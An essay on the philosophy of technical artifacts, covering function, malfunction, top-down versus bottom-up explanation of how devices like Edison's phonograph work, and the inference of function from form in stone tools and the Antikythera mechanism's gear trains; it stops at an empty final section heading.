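Broken artifacts make the difference between a possible use and a proper function clearer. Kroes (2001), in *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, examines the proposal that having a function is a disposition, like being soluble in water. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had fixed the meaning of "soluble" with two conditional statements:

- If someone puts x in water, then, if x dissolves, x is soluble.
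- If someone puts x in water, then, if x does not dissolve, x is not soluble.

Kroes writes the corresponding statements for a copying machine:

- If someone installs and operates x according to its instructions, then, if x produces copies, x is a copying machine.
- If someone installs and operates x according to its instructions, then, if x does not produce copies, x is not a copying machine.

Producing copies is neither sufficient nor necessary for being a copying machine. Almost any bureaucracy produces copies of documents as a by-product of its work, but that doesn't make it a copying machine. A copying machine with a paper jam produces no copies but is still a copying machine. By contrast, nobody would say that a lump that fails to dissolve is soluble but out of order.

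The rule of action fails in the same two ways. It implies that the guitar is a device for smashing loudspeakers. It also implies that a broken engine has no function, because operating it does not move the pump rods.

When people say that a jammed copier ought to make copies, they mean more than that they expect it to. A physicist might say that a photon ought to behave like a particle, but this only expresses an expectation that the evidence supports. De Ridder compares two complaints about a car. One morning it won't start, and the driver says that it ought to. The driver could have said this before having any experience of the car, because competent engineers designed it to provide transport. The car's sound has also regularly lulled a child to sleep. If the child stays awake one day, the driver may say that the car ought to have worked, but this claim is much weaker because only past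 experience supports it.

Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, analyzes such judgments in terms of reasons. To say that a drill is malfunctioning is to say that it has features that give people a reason not to drill with it. They may still have a reason to use it for something else, just as a burnt-out iron can be a good paperweight.

On this account, an object can malfunction only if someone designed it for the purpose it fails to serve. A stick that breaks while someone is prying open a tin of paint is not a malfunctioning tin opener. If lacking the capacity were enough, a sugar cube would be a malfunctioning airplane because it can't fly passengers. Franssen says that the stick does not *make* a tin opener, whereas a broken tin opener still *is* one. Both lack the required physical capacity, but they differ in their history.

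The rule of action shows that a Newcomen engine can drive pumps well, just as a guitar can serve well as a club. To show that driving pumps is the engine's function, one also has to know what its designers built it to do, or what use has since become standard.

Kroes argues that standards can apply even to uses an object wasn't designed for. An orange crate, for example, can be a bad or even dangerous chair. This contradicts the philosopher Beth Preston, who argued that only proper functions bring in standards. It is compatible with Franssen's view, because people can judge how well any object serves a purpose but can say it malfunctions only if it was supposed to serve that purpose.

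The line between malfunctioning and having no function is not always sharp. Kroes asks when a car stops being a car as someone takes it apart piece by piece, and thinks the answer will sometimes be arbitrary. People can also be generous in how they classify new designs that fail. Franssen recalls that many early jet engines exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition, yet they were still jet engines.

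### Justifying a function and explaining a capacity

De Ridder's main criticism is that Kroes merges two projects: stating the conditions under which a person may ascribe a proper function to an artifact, and explaining how the artifact's structure enables it to perform that function. Kroes wants results from both but uses only the physical facts that belong to the second.

An artifact's capacities belong to the object itself, but its function depends on its relations to designers and users. The function of a human heart also depends on more than the heart itself. Close study of hearts can show how they pump blood, but not that pumping blood is their function, since they also make a sound, which isn't their function. To justify the claim about function, biologists and philosophers have to look beyond the heart. Some consider what it contributes to the organism's survival and reproduction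 now, and others what the hearts of its ancestors contributed in the past.

De Ridder thinks that ascribing a function to an artifact and explaining how it works are largely independent. If ascribing a function required a detailed account of how the artifact works, only engineers could justifiably say that a television set is for watching programs. Someone could also explain what an object does without knowing that any of this is its function. Polanyi would have resisted this, since in his 1954 lecture he treats physical data about a machine as useless until someone has guessed its purpose. But the explanation of the Newcomen engine supports de Ridder, because every step up to the rocking of the beam is causal.

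An artifact's structure can't establish its proper function, but it can rule one out. An explanation of how an artifact can do something is good evidence for ascribing the corresponding function to it, and the lack of any possible explanation counts against it. De Ridder gives the example of a mad designer who intends to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks. The result is not a spacecraft, despite the designer's intention, because matchsticks could never compose one. Polanyi similarly accepts that a perpetual motion wheel described by the Marquis of Worcester in 1663 can be rejected on physical grounds, since it would violate the conservation of energy.

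The projects also overlap when an artifact breaks down. A broken engine doesn't drive its pumps, but an engineer can still explain how it was supposed to drive them. For example, a valve ought to close, and the steam would then condense. A repairer needs this explanation to find the fault, because they can recognize it only by comparing what the engine does with what it ought to do.

The "ought" in this account comes from the function, so de Ridder leaves its justification to a theory of functions and calls the approach "buck-passing". De Ridder chooses the theory of Vermaas and Houkes, which relies on the justified beliefs of the person who ascribes the function. In its original form, the theory has trouble with known malfunctions. Suppose a practical joker secretly removes the microphone from a phone. As long as the owner has good reason to think the phone can transmit a voice, the owner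 may ascribe that function to it. Once the owner discovers the joke and stops believing this, the phone would seem to have lost its function. De Ridder therefore changes the condition so that the owner has to believe the phone has the capacity *or should have it*.

One could object that the word "should" brings in the norm that the theory was meant to explain. De Ridder gives it two meanings: the phone would have had the capacity if nobody had interfered, or it ought to have the capacity given what the designers communicated about it. The second meaning is probably the more important one, because the first doesn't cover a phone that left the factory without a microphone and so never had the capacity. But the second makes sense only if designers are generally competent and truthful, as de Ridder acknowledges. Franssen describes the designer's side as a moral obligation, since what designers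 tell buyers about an artifact has the force of a promise. Nobody makes such a promise to someone who uses a cardboard box as a chair, so that person can't blame anyone else if it collapses.

The account might also be circular, since an explanation helps to justify a function while the function supplies the "ought" in the explanation. De Ridder answers that engineers don't need the function to justify their beliefs about the parts, because they get these beliefs from observation, experiments, experience and testimony, like other beliefs about physical things.

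Not everyone would trace the norm to people's beliefs and intentions in this way. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, argues that being a telephone is a real property of things in the world, and that the normative side of artifacts is part of reality and not only of our concepts. This would change what a proper function is, but it would not by itself let anyone deduce one from a physical description.

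De Ridder also doubts that technological explanations are as unusual as Kroes suggested. The steam engine example shows at most that they don't fit the deductive-nomological model, which many philosophers had already abandoned. To show that technological explanations form a special kind, Kroes would also have had to test them against causal, pragmatic and other accounts of explanation. If the task of justifying the function is set aside, only the artifact's behavior remains to be explained, and de Ridder treats this as explanation by mechanisms.

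Kroes later accepted that rules of action are not enough. In *Coherence of structural and functional descriptions of technical artefacts* (2006), he compares explanatory, analogical and practical inferences between the two kinds of description and suggests that practical ones may be the most important. He concedes that they can't fully account for how the descriptions fit together, and proposes that any adequate account must refer to the artifact's intentional features. Krohs, in *Structure and Coherence of Two-Model-Descriptions of Technical Artefacts* (2009), looks for the connection in a mapping between what the components contribute to the artifact's capacities and the physical relations in a model of its structure. Making such a mapping requires already having a functional account of the components. A person explaining a door buzzer can trace how current through the coil moves the arm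 and produces the buzz, but has to learn from its designers or users that the buzz is for announcing visitors.

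## Two ways of explaining how an artifact works

Someone who knows that a door buzzer is for announcing visitors may still want to know how it buzzes. In *Mechanistic artefact explanation*, de Ridder describes what good answers to such questions look like.

### Mechanisms and capacities

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behavior by describing the mechanism that produces it. The philosopher Stuart Glennan defines a mechanism as a complex system whose parts produce a behavior by interacting in regular ways, so that a change in one part leads to a predictable change in another. A mechanism is always *for* some behavior. For example, the buzzer's coil, arm and contact are a mechanism for buzzing.

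De Ridder's account also resembles an older one. In *Functional analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished two ways of explaining what a thing can do. The subsumption strategy shows that the ability is an instance of a general law. For example, a cork released underwater rises because, by Archimedes' principle, the water pushes it up with a force greater than its weight. The analytical strategy divides the ability into simpler ones. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task, and they do their tasks in the right order. For Cummins, a component's function is what it contributes to the larger ability under such an analysis. The heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes.

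One could also analyze the circulatory system's ability to make a throbbing noise, and the heart would then have the function of throbbing. Cummins replies that such an analysis is hardly worth doing. An analysis explains more when the component abilities are much simpler than the whole ability and different in kind from it, and when their organization is complicated. These are matters of degree, and so is how appropriate it is to talk about functions. Cummins deliberately ignores what designers and users intend, so the theory doesn't identify proper functions, but de Ridder doesn't need it to.

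### Edison's phonograph from both ends

De Ridder defines two strategies for explaining an artifact's behavior:

- **Top-down:** Divide the behavior into simpler sub-behaviors, and divide those again if possible. Show how they combine in space and time to produce the whole behavior, and indicate which components take care of each.
- **Bottom-up:** List the components, what they consist of and how they fit together. Show how these physical features give rise to various behaviors, then how those behaviors add up to the whole.

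De Ridder finds both strategies in the 1878 patent for Thomas Edison's phonograph, *Improvement in Phonograph or Speaking Machines*. The machine has a spirally grooved cylinder wrapped in metal foil. Clockwork turns the cylinder, and a screw thread on its shaft moves it sideways as it turns. The user speaks into a tube that ends in a diaphragm, a thin plate that vibrates with the voice. A hard point at the center of the diaphragm presses dents into the foil. To play the recording, the user returns the cylinder to its starting position and lets a finer point, mounted on a light spring, run over the dents. A thread connects the spring to a second diaphragm, which vibrates and reproduces the voice.

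A top-down explanation starts from the behavior of recording and replaying sound. It might divide this behavior as follows:

| Sub-behavior | Parts that take care of it |
|---|---|
| Turn sound into movement | speaking tube, first diaphragm |
| Turn movement into lasting marks | hard point, foil, grooved cylinder |
| Move the foil past the points | clockwork, shaft, threaded support, grooved cylinder |
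| Turn the marks back into movement | foil, finer point, spring |
| Turn movement back into sound | thread, second diaphragm, second tube |

Edison reasons this way about the speaking tube, which may be "of any desired character" as long as it has slots or holes that strengthen hissing consonants. He also allows clockwork "or other source of power" to turn the cylinder. In both cases he specifies what a part has to do and leaves open how it does it.

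For the cylinder, by contrast, Edison starts with physical details and works upward from them. The groove has ten turns to the inch, and the screw on the shaft has ten threads to the inch. One full rotation therefore moves the cylinder sideways by a tenth of an inch, the distance from one turn of the groove to the next. This keeps the hard point opposite the groove for the whole length of the cylinder. Foil that yields under the point and then keeps its shape ends up with a spiral track of dents, and a second point following the track can repeat the first point's movements.

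As the table shows, one part can contribute to several sub-behaviors. The cylinder helps both to mark the foil and to move it, and the foil receives the marks during recording and pushes the finer point during playback. A sub-behavior can also require several parts. Moving the foil, for example, takes four parts working together. De Ridder describes this as a many-to-many mapping between sub-behaviors and physical parts.

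Both strategies end with this mapping, but they differ in which set the explainer lists first. Each set also helps define the other. The list of sub-behaviors shows which of the many things a part does are relevant, so an explainer can ignore that foil reflects light. The list of parts shows where in the machine to look for each sub-behavior.

A top-down explainer can't ignore the parts until the end, however, because the choice of parts affects how to divide the behavior. Edison's patent includes other ways of recording. In one, the diaphragm moves a thread from side to side while rollers press it into paper, leaving a wavy line. In another, the diaphragm presses on a pen, which deposits more or less ink. All three methods turn movement into lasting marks, but their sub-behaviors differ, since only the pen method involves ink flowing onto paper. An explainer therefore divides the behavior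 until forced to choose among equivalent devices, and that choice determines the next division.

De Ridder lets the process end with the smallest components on the assembly drawings. The further question of why foil keeps a dent belongs to natural science, not engineering. In the 2007 dissertation, de Ridder adds that the stopping point varies between fields. A mechanical engineer takes an alloy's strength as given, while a materials engineer wants to explain it.

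The two strategies resemble Cummins's, but de Ridder points out two differences. Cummins's strategies are incomplete without each other, whereas either of de Ridder's can explain an artifact's behavior alone. Also, one could carry out both of Cummins's strategies by describing only what things do, while a bottom-up explanation has to describe what they consist of.

### Why the top-down strategy fails for a paperclip

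To use a paperclip, a person bends its loops apart and slides it over some papers. The wire then tries to return to its original shape and so presses the papers together. Hooke's law describes the force:

F = −kX

Here X is how far the person has bent the wire, k is the wire's stiffness, and the minus sign means that the force acts against the bending. Bending the loops twice as far doubles the force, up to an elastic limit beyond which the wire stays bent. According to the National Archives' *Holding It Together* (2021), one problem that inventors of the paperclip faced in the late nineteenth century was finding wire soft enough to bend properly but hard enough to hold the papers, and steel wire solved it.

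This is a bottom-up explanation, which goes from the material and shape of the wire to the grip on the papers. A top-down explanation would have to divide the gripping into simpler behaviors, and there aren't any. It would consist only of the claim that this piece of metal exerts a force when someone bends its loops, which is the behavior that needed explaining. The top-down strategy works better for a clip with two legs and a coiled spring, because the legs and spring do different things.

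De Ridder concludes that a top-down explanation is informative only for artifacts with some complexity. Cummins likewise thought that analysis has little point where organization plays little part. In his example, a synthesizer and a bell may make similar sounds, but only explaining the synthesizer requires a hypothesis about how its capacities work together. The paperclip is like the bell. Explaining its grip by Hooke's law is close to what Cummins calls subsumption, since the law applies to many things besides paperclips.

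### Human actions and other conditions

De Ridder holds that an explanation of how an artifact works always has to refer to human action. An object has a capacity if it will respond in a certain way when something happens to it, provided that the circumstances are suitable and nothing interferes. A doorbell, for example, has the capacity to ring when pressed. Human actions trigger such capacities, as when someone presses the button, bends a paperclip to slide it onto papers, or speaks into a tube.

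Only the physical side of a person's action matters when explaining how an artifact works. Beckoning to someone is an intentional action, but it also involves a hand moving along a path. Putting a paperclip on some papers also involves certain movements, and the clip would hold just as well if a robot or a skillful monkey made them. The person's intentions help explain why anyone designed or used the clip, rather than how it works.

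Kroes's explanation of the Newcomen engine included the operator's actions among its premises. On de Ridder's account, the explanation needs only the opening and closing of the valves, whatever causes them. But this weakens de Ridder's claim that human action distinguishes explanations of artifacts from those in natural science. If the valve movements matter only as physical events, a physicist could include them in an explanation like any other events.

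Some components exist to create suitable circumstances when these don't arise naturally. In an earlier paper, *Functional explanation for technical artifacts*, De Ridder shows this with Edison's electric lamp. The light comes from a carbonized cotton thread that glows when a current heats it. The thread has a resistance of 100 to 500 ohms, or as much as 2,000 if coiled. It would burn up in ordinary air, so Edison sealed it in a glass bulb with the air pumped out to a millionth of an atmosphere. The lamp needs the vacuum, but a vacuum is hard to describe as a part that does something, because it is an absence of air.

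De Ridder therefore distinguishes components that contribute to a function from those that enable it. In the lamp, the glowing thread contributes to the function, while the vacuum enables it by preventing something that would normally happen. Other enablers bring about conditions that would not normally exist, as oil does when it lubricates a car engine. The lamp's platinum wires do both. They contribute by carrying current to the thread, and they also enable the function because platinum expands with heat almost as much as glass does, so the wires don't crack the bulb.

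The distinction helps explain why complex artifacts have so many parts that seem unrelated to their function, such as the seal and cooling system of a boiler pump. But it isn't always clear which parts are enablers. De Ridder counts the tracking mechanism of a CD player as one because it lets the laser read the right bumps. By that standard, the screw that keeps the phonograph's point over the groove is also just an enabler, although Edison included the cylinder's sideways movement in one of the patent's four claims.

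### Can an explanation leave out the physical details?

According to de Ridder, a top-down explanation can be complete without any account of how the components do what they do. An explainer can say that a diaphragm vibrates with the voice and a point dents the foil without knowing anything about the diaphragm's elasticity or the foil's softness. De Ridder calls this "realization-independency". The explanation would still be good whatever the underlying facts were, as long as the components did what it says they do.

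De Ridder thinks that Jon Elster and Michael Taylor set too high a standard for explanations. Elster wrote that a more detailed explanation is "an end in itself", and Taylor wanted explanations to be as fine-grained as possible. According to De Ridder, people usually need only a rough idea of how simple behaviors make up a complex one. Engineers need the same kind of overview early in a project, when they are comparing concepts, and bottom-up explanations later, when they have to choose materials and dimensions.

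De Ridder also criticizes the philosopher Carl Craver for relying too much on top-down explanation. Craver wrote that to understand a mechanism is just to understand how one activity leads to the next. De Ridder objects that a person who knows this can still sensibly ask which properties of the materials make the activities possible. He also points out that a purely behavioral explanation is impossible, because the choice of components determines how to divide the behavior.

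This last objection seems to conflict with realization-independency, because the physical realization can't be irrelevant to an explanation if it determines how the explainer divides the behavior. The best answer is probably that a top-down explanation is independent only of the details below the level where it stops. "The point dents the foil" already assumes that Edison chose dents instead of ink. But it doesn't depend on why the foil keeps a dent, and Edison himself allowed for paper or "other yielding material". The paperclip has no level below which the details stop mattering, so realization-independency can't hold for every artifact.

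### De Winter's box-moving device

*A Pragmatic Account of Mechanistic Artifact Explanation* (De Winter, 2011) compares the strategies by applying both to one invented device. A person puts a wooden box on the left side, and it slides down a slope to the foot of an elevator. When the person pulls a handle, the elevator lifts the box, which then slides down a second slope and drops into a cup on the right. De Winter gives three answers to someone who sees only the box going in and coming out and asks how the device works.

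The first is a short top-down explanation. It divides the journey into sliding down, going up and sliding down again, and assigns these stages to the first slope, the elevator and the second slope.

The second is also top-down, but it further divides each stage into the effects of forces. Gravity pulls the box down, and the slope pushes back at a right angle to its surface. Together these forces leave a pull along the slope equal to the box's weight times the sine of the slope's angle. Friction opposes this pull, and the box slides if the friction is smaller.

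The third explanation is bottom-up. It begins with a 0.5 kg oak box and a set of oak components, several of them with lubricated 30-degree slopes. One component is a rod with a sloping foot screwed firmly onto it. Oak is strong enough to support the box, whereas slopes of whipped cream would collapse. The box weighs 4.9 newtons, and the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, so the pull along the slope is

4.9 N × 0.5 = 2.45 N

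Lubrication keeps the friction below 2.45 newtons, so the box slides. The foot of the rod is solid enough to lift the box, and a neighboring block keeps the box from sliding off on the way up. The explanation ends with the order of the three movements.

The bottom-up explanation contains more physical information than the top-down one and divides the device differently. A top-down explainer identifies components by what they do, and so would naturally group the rod and the neighboring block as one elevator system, since both help to raise the box. De Winter calls such units F-components, for "functional". A bottom-up explainer identifies components before knowing what they do, and so tends to pick out single pieces of material, which De Winter calls S-components, for "structural". The two may coincide, as when one solid block does one job, but they need not, which is de Ridder's many-to-many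 mapping applied to parts.

Even someone who starts by listing the parts needs to know what behavior the list is supposed to explain, and De Winter's description of the structural perspective slightly understates this. De Winter's bottom-up explanation mentions the oak's strength, but not its color or the age of the tree, because strength is relevant to carrying a box.

### Choosing an explanation for a purpose

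De Winter argues that the best explanation depends on what the person asking wants to do with it and what they already know, so the bottom-up explanation is not always the best, even though it contains the most information.

A person who wants to use the device can predict from any of the three explanations that it won't work upside down, and that pulling the handle too early will leave the box underneath the elevator. Only the bottom-up explanation specifies that the parts are oak, so the person needs that one to infer that metal screws can fasten the device to a base. But conclusions drawn from the top-down explanations are more likely to apply to other box-movers, including those made of plastic.

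How detailed a top-down explanation should be depends on what the person already knows. Before anyone had traveled into space, someone asking whether the device would work in an orbiting space station would have needed the explanation that mentions forces. In that explanation, the box slides because the slope pushes back against its weight, which would not happen in orbit. Today most people have seen pictures of objects floating in space stations, so the short explanation would be enough.

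Now suppose that the person wants to build a new box-mover that is fireproof and as flat as possible. Oak is no longer an option and the slopes need redesigning, so most of the bottom-up explanation is useless. The explanation in terms of forces is useful because it allows the designer to calculate the gentlest slope that works. De Winter doesn't carry out this calculation, but it is short. On the usual textbook assumption, friction is at most a fixed fraction μ of the force with which the slope pushes back, which is the weight times the cosine of the angle. The box therefore slides if

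weight × sin α > μ × weight × cos α, or tan α > μ

A 30-degree slope works if μ is below about 0.58. If lubrication reduced μ to 0.1, a slope of 6 degrees would be enough.

The short explanation is best for a designer who already knows from experience which slopes work for which materials, and for a manager who plans to hand over the slopes to one expert and the elevator to another, because neither needs the formula. The bottom-up explanation is best for a designer whose requirements and costs resemble the original ones, because the old device is then a good starting point. It also helps this designer change the material safely. A designer who knows that the oak is there to carry the weight of the box will look for something equally solid.

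De Ridder associated bottom-up explanations mainly with engineering and top-down ones with everyday life and early design. The owner with the screws and the designer of the fireproof box-mover are exceptions. De Winter's only evidence is invented cases, which show that each kind of explanation could be the most useful for somebody, but not how often real people need each.

Sometimes no mechanistic explanation answers the question. If the device failed a minute ago and now works, a person who asks why may want to know what has changed, and the right answer is that someone repaired the handle. Edison's patent for the lamp also shows that what needs explaining depends on circumstances. Earlier lamps had flickered and broken, so he took care to explain why the light was steady and why the glass didn't crack. People now take both for granted.

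De Ridder and De Winter also disagree about which strategy better shows what makes a difference to an artifact's behavior. In the dissertation, de Ridder argued for top-down explanations, because changing a sub-behavior usually affects the outcome, while changing a material often doesn't. For example, a box-mover made of plastic would still move boxes. A bottom-up explanation lists materials and dimensions, which "incorrectly suggests" that they are crucial.

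De Winter agrees that the top-down explanation is better but rejects this argument for it. The bottom-up explanation of the box-mover does include the kind of factor that makes a difference, namely the rule that the box slides only if the pull along the slope exceeds the friction. It mentions oak as relevant to the device's behavior, but not as crucial. De Winter prefers the top-down explanation because it is more efficient. If two explanations are equally correct and contain the same information about what makes a difference, the one that takes less work to construct is better.

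De Ridder's argument may be stronger than De Winter allows. The weight of the box cancels out of the formula for sliding, so on the textbook assumption it makes no difference to sliding, though it does affect whether the oak can support the box. But the bottom-up explanation gives the weight and a friction limit of 2.45 newtons, so a reader could easily conclude that a heavier box might behave differently on the slope. A reader who can't tell which numbers are relevant won't get the same information from both explanations, and for that reader the longer one is less helpful as well as less efficient.

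### When it helps to mention functions

All these explanations describe what parts do, and an explainer can often do that without the word "function". Van Eck and Weber (2014), in *Function Ascription and Explanation*, examine when it helps to say that something has a function. Their standard is that an explanation should mention all the factors that make a difference to what it explains, and no others. They apply this standard to three questions.

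One question about an artifact is why somebody produced it. For the computer mouse, a possible answer is that its designer, Douglas Engelbart, justifiably ascribed to it the function of indicating positions on a screen. Using the theory of Vermaas and Houkes, van Eck and Weber construct a longer answer that doesn't mention functions. Engelbart had a plan for using the mouse, believed that it could indicate positions and that this would help the plan succeed, could justify these beliefs, and communicated them to others. This answer leads to further details that affected whether the mouse went into production, such as what the goal was and which managers Engelbart had to persuade. Van Eck and Weber conclude that the answer in terms of functions is only a first step toward a satisfactory one.

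One could object that the longer answer only spells out the shorter one, since on this theory justifiably ascribing a function is the same as having such a plan and such beliefs. The word "function" would then be shorthand for the longer answer, not irrelevant to it. But van Eck and Weber reach the same result with other theories of function. On Beth Preston's theory, for example, the mouse exists because a designer wanted something with a certain capacity, and saying that the designer also ascribed a function to that capacity adds nothing to the explanation.

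Functions are much more useful for explaining why an artifact doesn't do what people expect of it. Someone who asks why an electric screwdriver won't drive screws is comparing it with one that works. The two may supply and carry electricity in the same way and differ only in how well they convert it into torque. A full description of the mechanism would consist mostly of things the two screwdrivers have in common, which can't explain why one fails.

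Van Eck and Weber illustrate this with a method that the engineers Bell, Snooke and Price developed for analyzing faults. It describes each function by a trigger, an effect and a purpose. For a car's stop lights, the trigger is that the driver presses the brake pedal, the effect is that the red lights come on, and the purpose is to warn the driver behind. The description omits the levers of the pedal and the wiring of the lamps. It allows an engineer to distinguish two kinds of fault:

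- The driver presses the pedal, but the lights stay off. The engineer should check for a break in the lamps' circuit or damage to the connection between the pedal and the circuit.
- The lights are on, but nobody is pressing the pedal. The engineer should check the connection first.

The purpose helps the engineer recognize that something is wrong, because the driver behind gets no warning, while the effect helps the engineer find out what the fault is. Van Eck and Weber argue that a description of the effect alone (an effect function) is better suited to finding the fault than a full account of the energy going in and out, which includes irrelevant details such as the heat the lamps give off.

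De Ridder claimed that leaving out physical details need not make an explanation worse. Van Eck and Weber go further and claim that leaving them out makes explanations of malfunctions better. This contradicts Craver and others, who hold that a more complete description of a mechanism always explains more. Van Eck and Weber's claim also applies outside engineering. If a blood clot blocks a vessel, a doctor can explain a patient's poor circulation by saying that the vessel fails to transport blood, without describing how the heart muscle contracts.

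Some details are still necessary, though. The description of the stop lights narrows the search, but to explain a particular failure, the engineer still has to find the broken wire, which is a structural detail. The engineer also has to know that the pedal is connected to the lamps to think of checking that connection. Leaving out details improves the explanation only when they concern parts that work.

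The last question is how an artifact is able to do what it does. Van Eck and Weber think that answering it requires a full mechanistic explanation, because every component that contributes makes a difference. Mentioning functions still helps the explainer select the behaviors that contribute. An electric wok's heating coil converts electricity into radiation, and knowing that this helps to spread heat across the bowl deepens a person's understanding of how the wok works. But De Winter's manager asks this question about the box-mover and needs only three sub-behaviors and the names of the parts responsible, so the type of question doesn't determine how much detail to include.

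Engineers often ask how a product works because they want to improve it, and then they need to compare components by their functions. In an example van Eck and Weber discuss, an electric wok heated its bowl unevenly because its heating elements sat in too narrow a channel, and the redesign included a thicker bowl of a different shape. Both bowls conduct heat, so describing them as heat conductors doesn't distinguish them. An engineer could measure how evenly each bowl heats up and describe the difference in purely physical terms, but the bowl that heats more evenly is better only because the wok is supposed to heat food evenly.

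## Working out the function and design of an unknown artifact

Someone who knows that a device moves boxes can look for the parts that move them. Archaeologists often have only the object, so they have to work out what people used it for, and sometimes whether anyone made it.

### Stone tools

Kroes calls this situation "function follows form" and describes it as the mirror image of design. An archaeologist supposes a function to explain a structure, whereas a designer devises a structure to fulfill a function. For example, a stone may have a thin, sharp edge because an early human made it for cutting. Kroes draws on *Visual Abductive Reasoning in Archaeology* (Shelley, 1996), which treats such reasoning as abduction and examines the role of mental images in it.

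Thagard and Shelley (1997), in *Abductive reasoning*, illustrate this with a driver who finds a scratch on a parked car. The driver might picture another car pulling up alongside and its door swinging open. This can be quicker than searching general rules about scratches, because the picture shows what was close enough to do the damage. Their archaeological example is the notched skullcap of an australopithecine, an early relative of humans, which excavators found in a South African cave in 1949. They discuss the hypothesis that a leopard's jaws made the notches, though notches might also suggest a weapon.

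They also argue that explaining something is different from deducing it. One can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, an archaeologist may infer from a stone's worn edge that people cut things with it, but it is the cutting that explains the wear.

Wear is some of the best evidence for how people used a stone, because it forms mechanically. But *Use-Trace Epistemology and the Logic of Inference* (2016) concludes that the step from wear to a human activity is abductive and no more certain than any other abduction. A different activity might have left the same marks. One structure can serve several functions, a general problem that Kroes calls structural equivalence.

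Wear is also evidence of how people used a stone, but not of what its maker intended. To infer that intention from the stone's shape, archaeologists have to assume that the maker had a blueprint and shaped the stone to match it. AcaWiki's *Slippery and Billy*, a summary of a paper on stone artifacts, describes this assumption as the premise behind classifying stone tools by form. If different ways of striking and reusing a stone can lead to the same shape, the shape is weak evidence of a blueprint.

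### The gears of the Antikythera mechanism

A more complicated object gives an investigator more evidence. In 1900, sponge divers discovered an ancient shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera. Two years later, somebody noticed pieces of a bronze machine among the finds. According to *The Cosmos in the Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth and Jones, 2012), the machine dates from about the second century BC and now consists of 82 corroded fragments. They contain 30 gears, 27 of them in the largest fragment.

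The classicist Albert Rehm suggested in unpublished notes of 1905–1906 that the machine displayed the planets. One of its dials seemed to have five concentric rings, and the Greeks knew five planets. In 2004, Michael Wright established that the rings are a single spiral with five turns, and the dial turned out to be a calendar. Rehm may still have been right that the machine displayed planets, but the five supposed rings were not evidence for it.

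The gears support a much stronger inference. When two gears mesh, the same number of teeth pass on each, so a gear with 64 teeth turns a gear with 38 teeth 64/38 times for each turn of its own. The train that links the Sun's pointer to the Moon's has three such steps:

1. The Sun's gear has 64 teeth and drives a gear with 38.
2. A gear with 48 teeth, on the same axle as the 38, drives a gear with 24.
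3. A gear with 127 teeth, on the same axle as the 24, drives the Moon's gear, which has 32.

For every turn of the Sun's gear, the Moon's gear therefore makes

(64/38) × (48/24) × (127/32) = 254/19 ≈ 13.36842 turns

The Sun appears to go around the zodiac once a year. In 19 years there are almost exactly 235 lunar months, measured from one full moon to the next. The Moon goes around the zodiac 235 + 19 = 254 times in those 19 years, because between full moons it has to complete a circuit and then catch up with the Sun, which has moved on. The American Mathematical Society's *The Antikythera Mechanism I* gives the modern value as 13.368267 circuits a year. A pointer driven by gears with the ratio 254/19 would drift from the Moon's average position by only about one degree in 19 years.

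Concluding from this match alone that the gears were meant to track the Moon would be affirming the consequent. But the maker would have had few other reasons to cut a gear with 127 teeth. The number is half of 254, and because it is prime, the maker couldn't have replaced the gear with smaller ones.

This reasoning can become circular, however, because nobody can directly count the teeth on most of the gears. The historian Derek de Solla Price had to estimate the numbers, and according to *Price's Metonic Gear Train*, he and the physicist Charalambos Karakalos disagreed about some of them. If a damaged gear could have had 126, 127 or 128 teeth, a researcher who already suspects that it tracked the Moon has a reason to choose 127.

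Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues (2006), in *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, reduced this risk with three-dimensional X-ray images of the gears. They measured the angles from a gear's presumed center to its surviving tooth tips and compared them with models of evenly spaced teeth. They then chose the number of teeth that fitted best, moving the center where its position was unclear.

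### Using the function to find missing gears

The 2006 study could also use inscriptions on the machine, a kind of evidence that stone tools don't provide. One inscription mentions a "spiral divided into 235 sections". The team found 34 of the divisions on the upper back dial and calculated from their spacing that there had been 235 in all. From 48 divisions on the lower dial, they calculated a total of 223, which also appears in the inscriptions. The Saros, a Babylonian cycle after which similar eclipses recur, lasts 223 lunar months.

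Sixteen small groups of characters survive between the divisions of the lower dial. Each contains the initial of the Greek word for the Moon, the Sun or both. The team compared their positions with the dates of actual eclipses and found that the pattern matches exactly from 121 possible starting dates between 400 and 1 BC. Assuming that the dial predicted eclipses, they could then work out where 35 lost groups had probably been.

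Once researchers knew what a dial displayed, they could calculate how fast its pointer had to turn. The upper pointer has to make five turns in 19 years, but the surviving gears do not connect to it. Freeth and colleagues therefore accepted an earlier proposal that four gears had been lost from this part of the machine. They added only one more gear to drive the eclipse dial, on a shaft that had visibly broken off.

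They used the same approach to explain two gears mounted on a large wheel at the back. One has a pin that slides in a slot in the other, and because the two turn on slightly different centers, the slotted gear speeds up and slows down. Researchers had noticed the pin and slot before, but had rejected the idea that they were related to the Moon. The large wheel had no known use either.

The 2006 explanation is that these parts reproduce the uneven motion of the Moon, which moves faster when it is closer to the Earth. The point where the Moon is farthest away itself moves slowly around the sky, so the large wheel has to carry the pair of gears around at that speed. The required speed follows from the two cycles on the back dials. The Moon makes 254/19 circuits of the zodiac a year. The Saros contains 239 of the periods from one farthest point to the next, so there are (235 × 239)/(19 × 223)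 of these in a year. The difference is

254/19 − (235 × 239)/(19 × 223) = (56,642 − 56,165)/4,237 = 477/4,237 = (9 × 53)/(19 × 223)

The Moon's farthest point completes one turn in about 8.9 years. The gear ratio for this rate has 53 as a factor, and because 53 is prime, the train needs a gear whose number of teeth is a multiple of 53. The machine has two gears with 53 teeth, an awkward number to mark out. Their effects cancel in the train leading to the eclipse dial, so they would be unnecessary if they served only that dial. They make sense if the large wheel also had to follow the Moon's farthest point.

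The size of the variation fits less exactly. The pin is 9.6 millimeters from its center and the two centers are about 1.1 millimeters apart, so the variation is about 6.5 degrees. The astronomer Hipparchos, whose theory the gears seem to embody, made two estimates that would require 5.9 or 4.5 degrees. The team thinks the difficulty of measuring the corroded axles could explain the difference.

This explanation also solves a problem with the pointers' direction. Each meshing reverses the rotation, so after the three meshings from Sun to Moon the pointers would turn in opposite directions, unlike the Sun and Moon in the sky. Price had proposed an additional gear to correct this. In the 2006 model, the motion passes through three more meshings before it reaches the front, and the total of six makes the pointers turn the same way.

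### The lost front and the leftover gear

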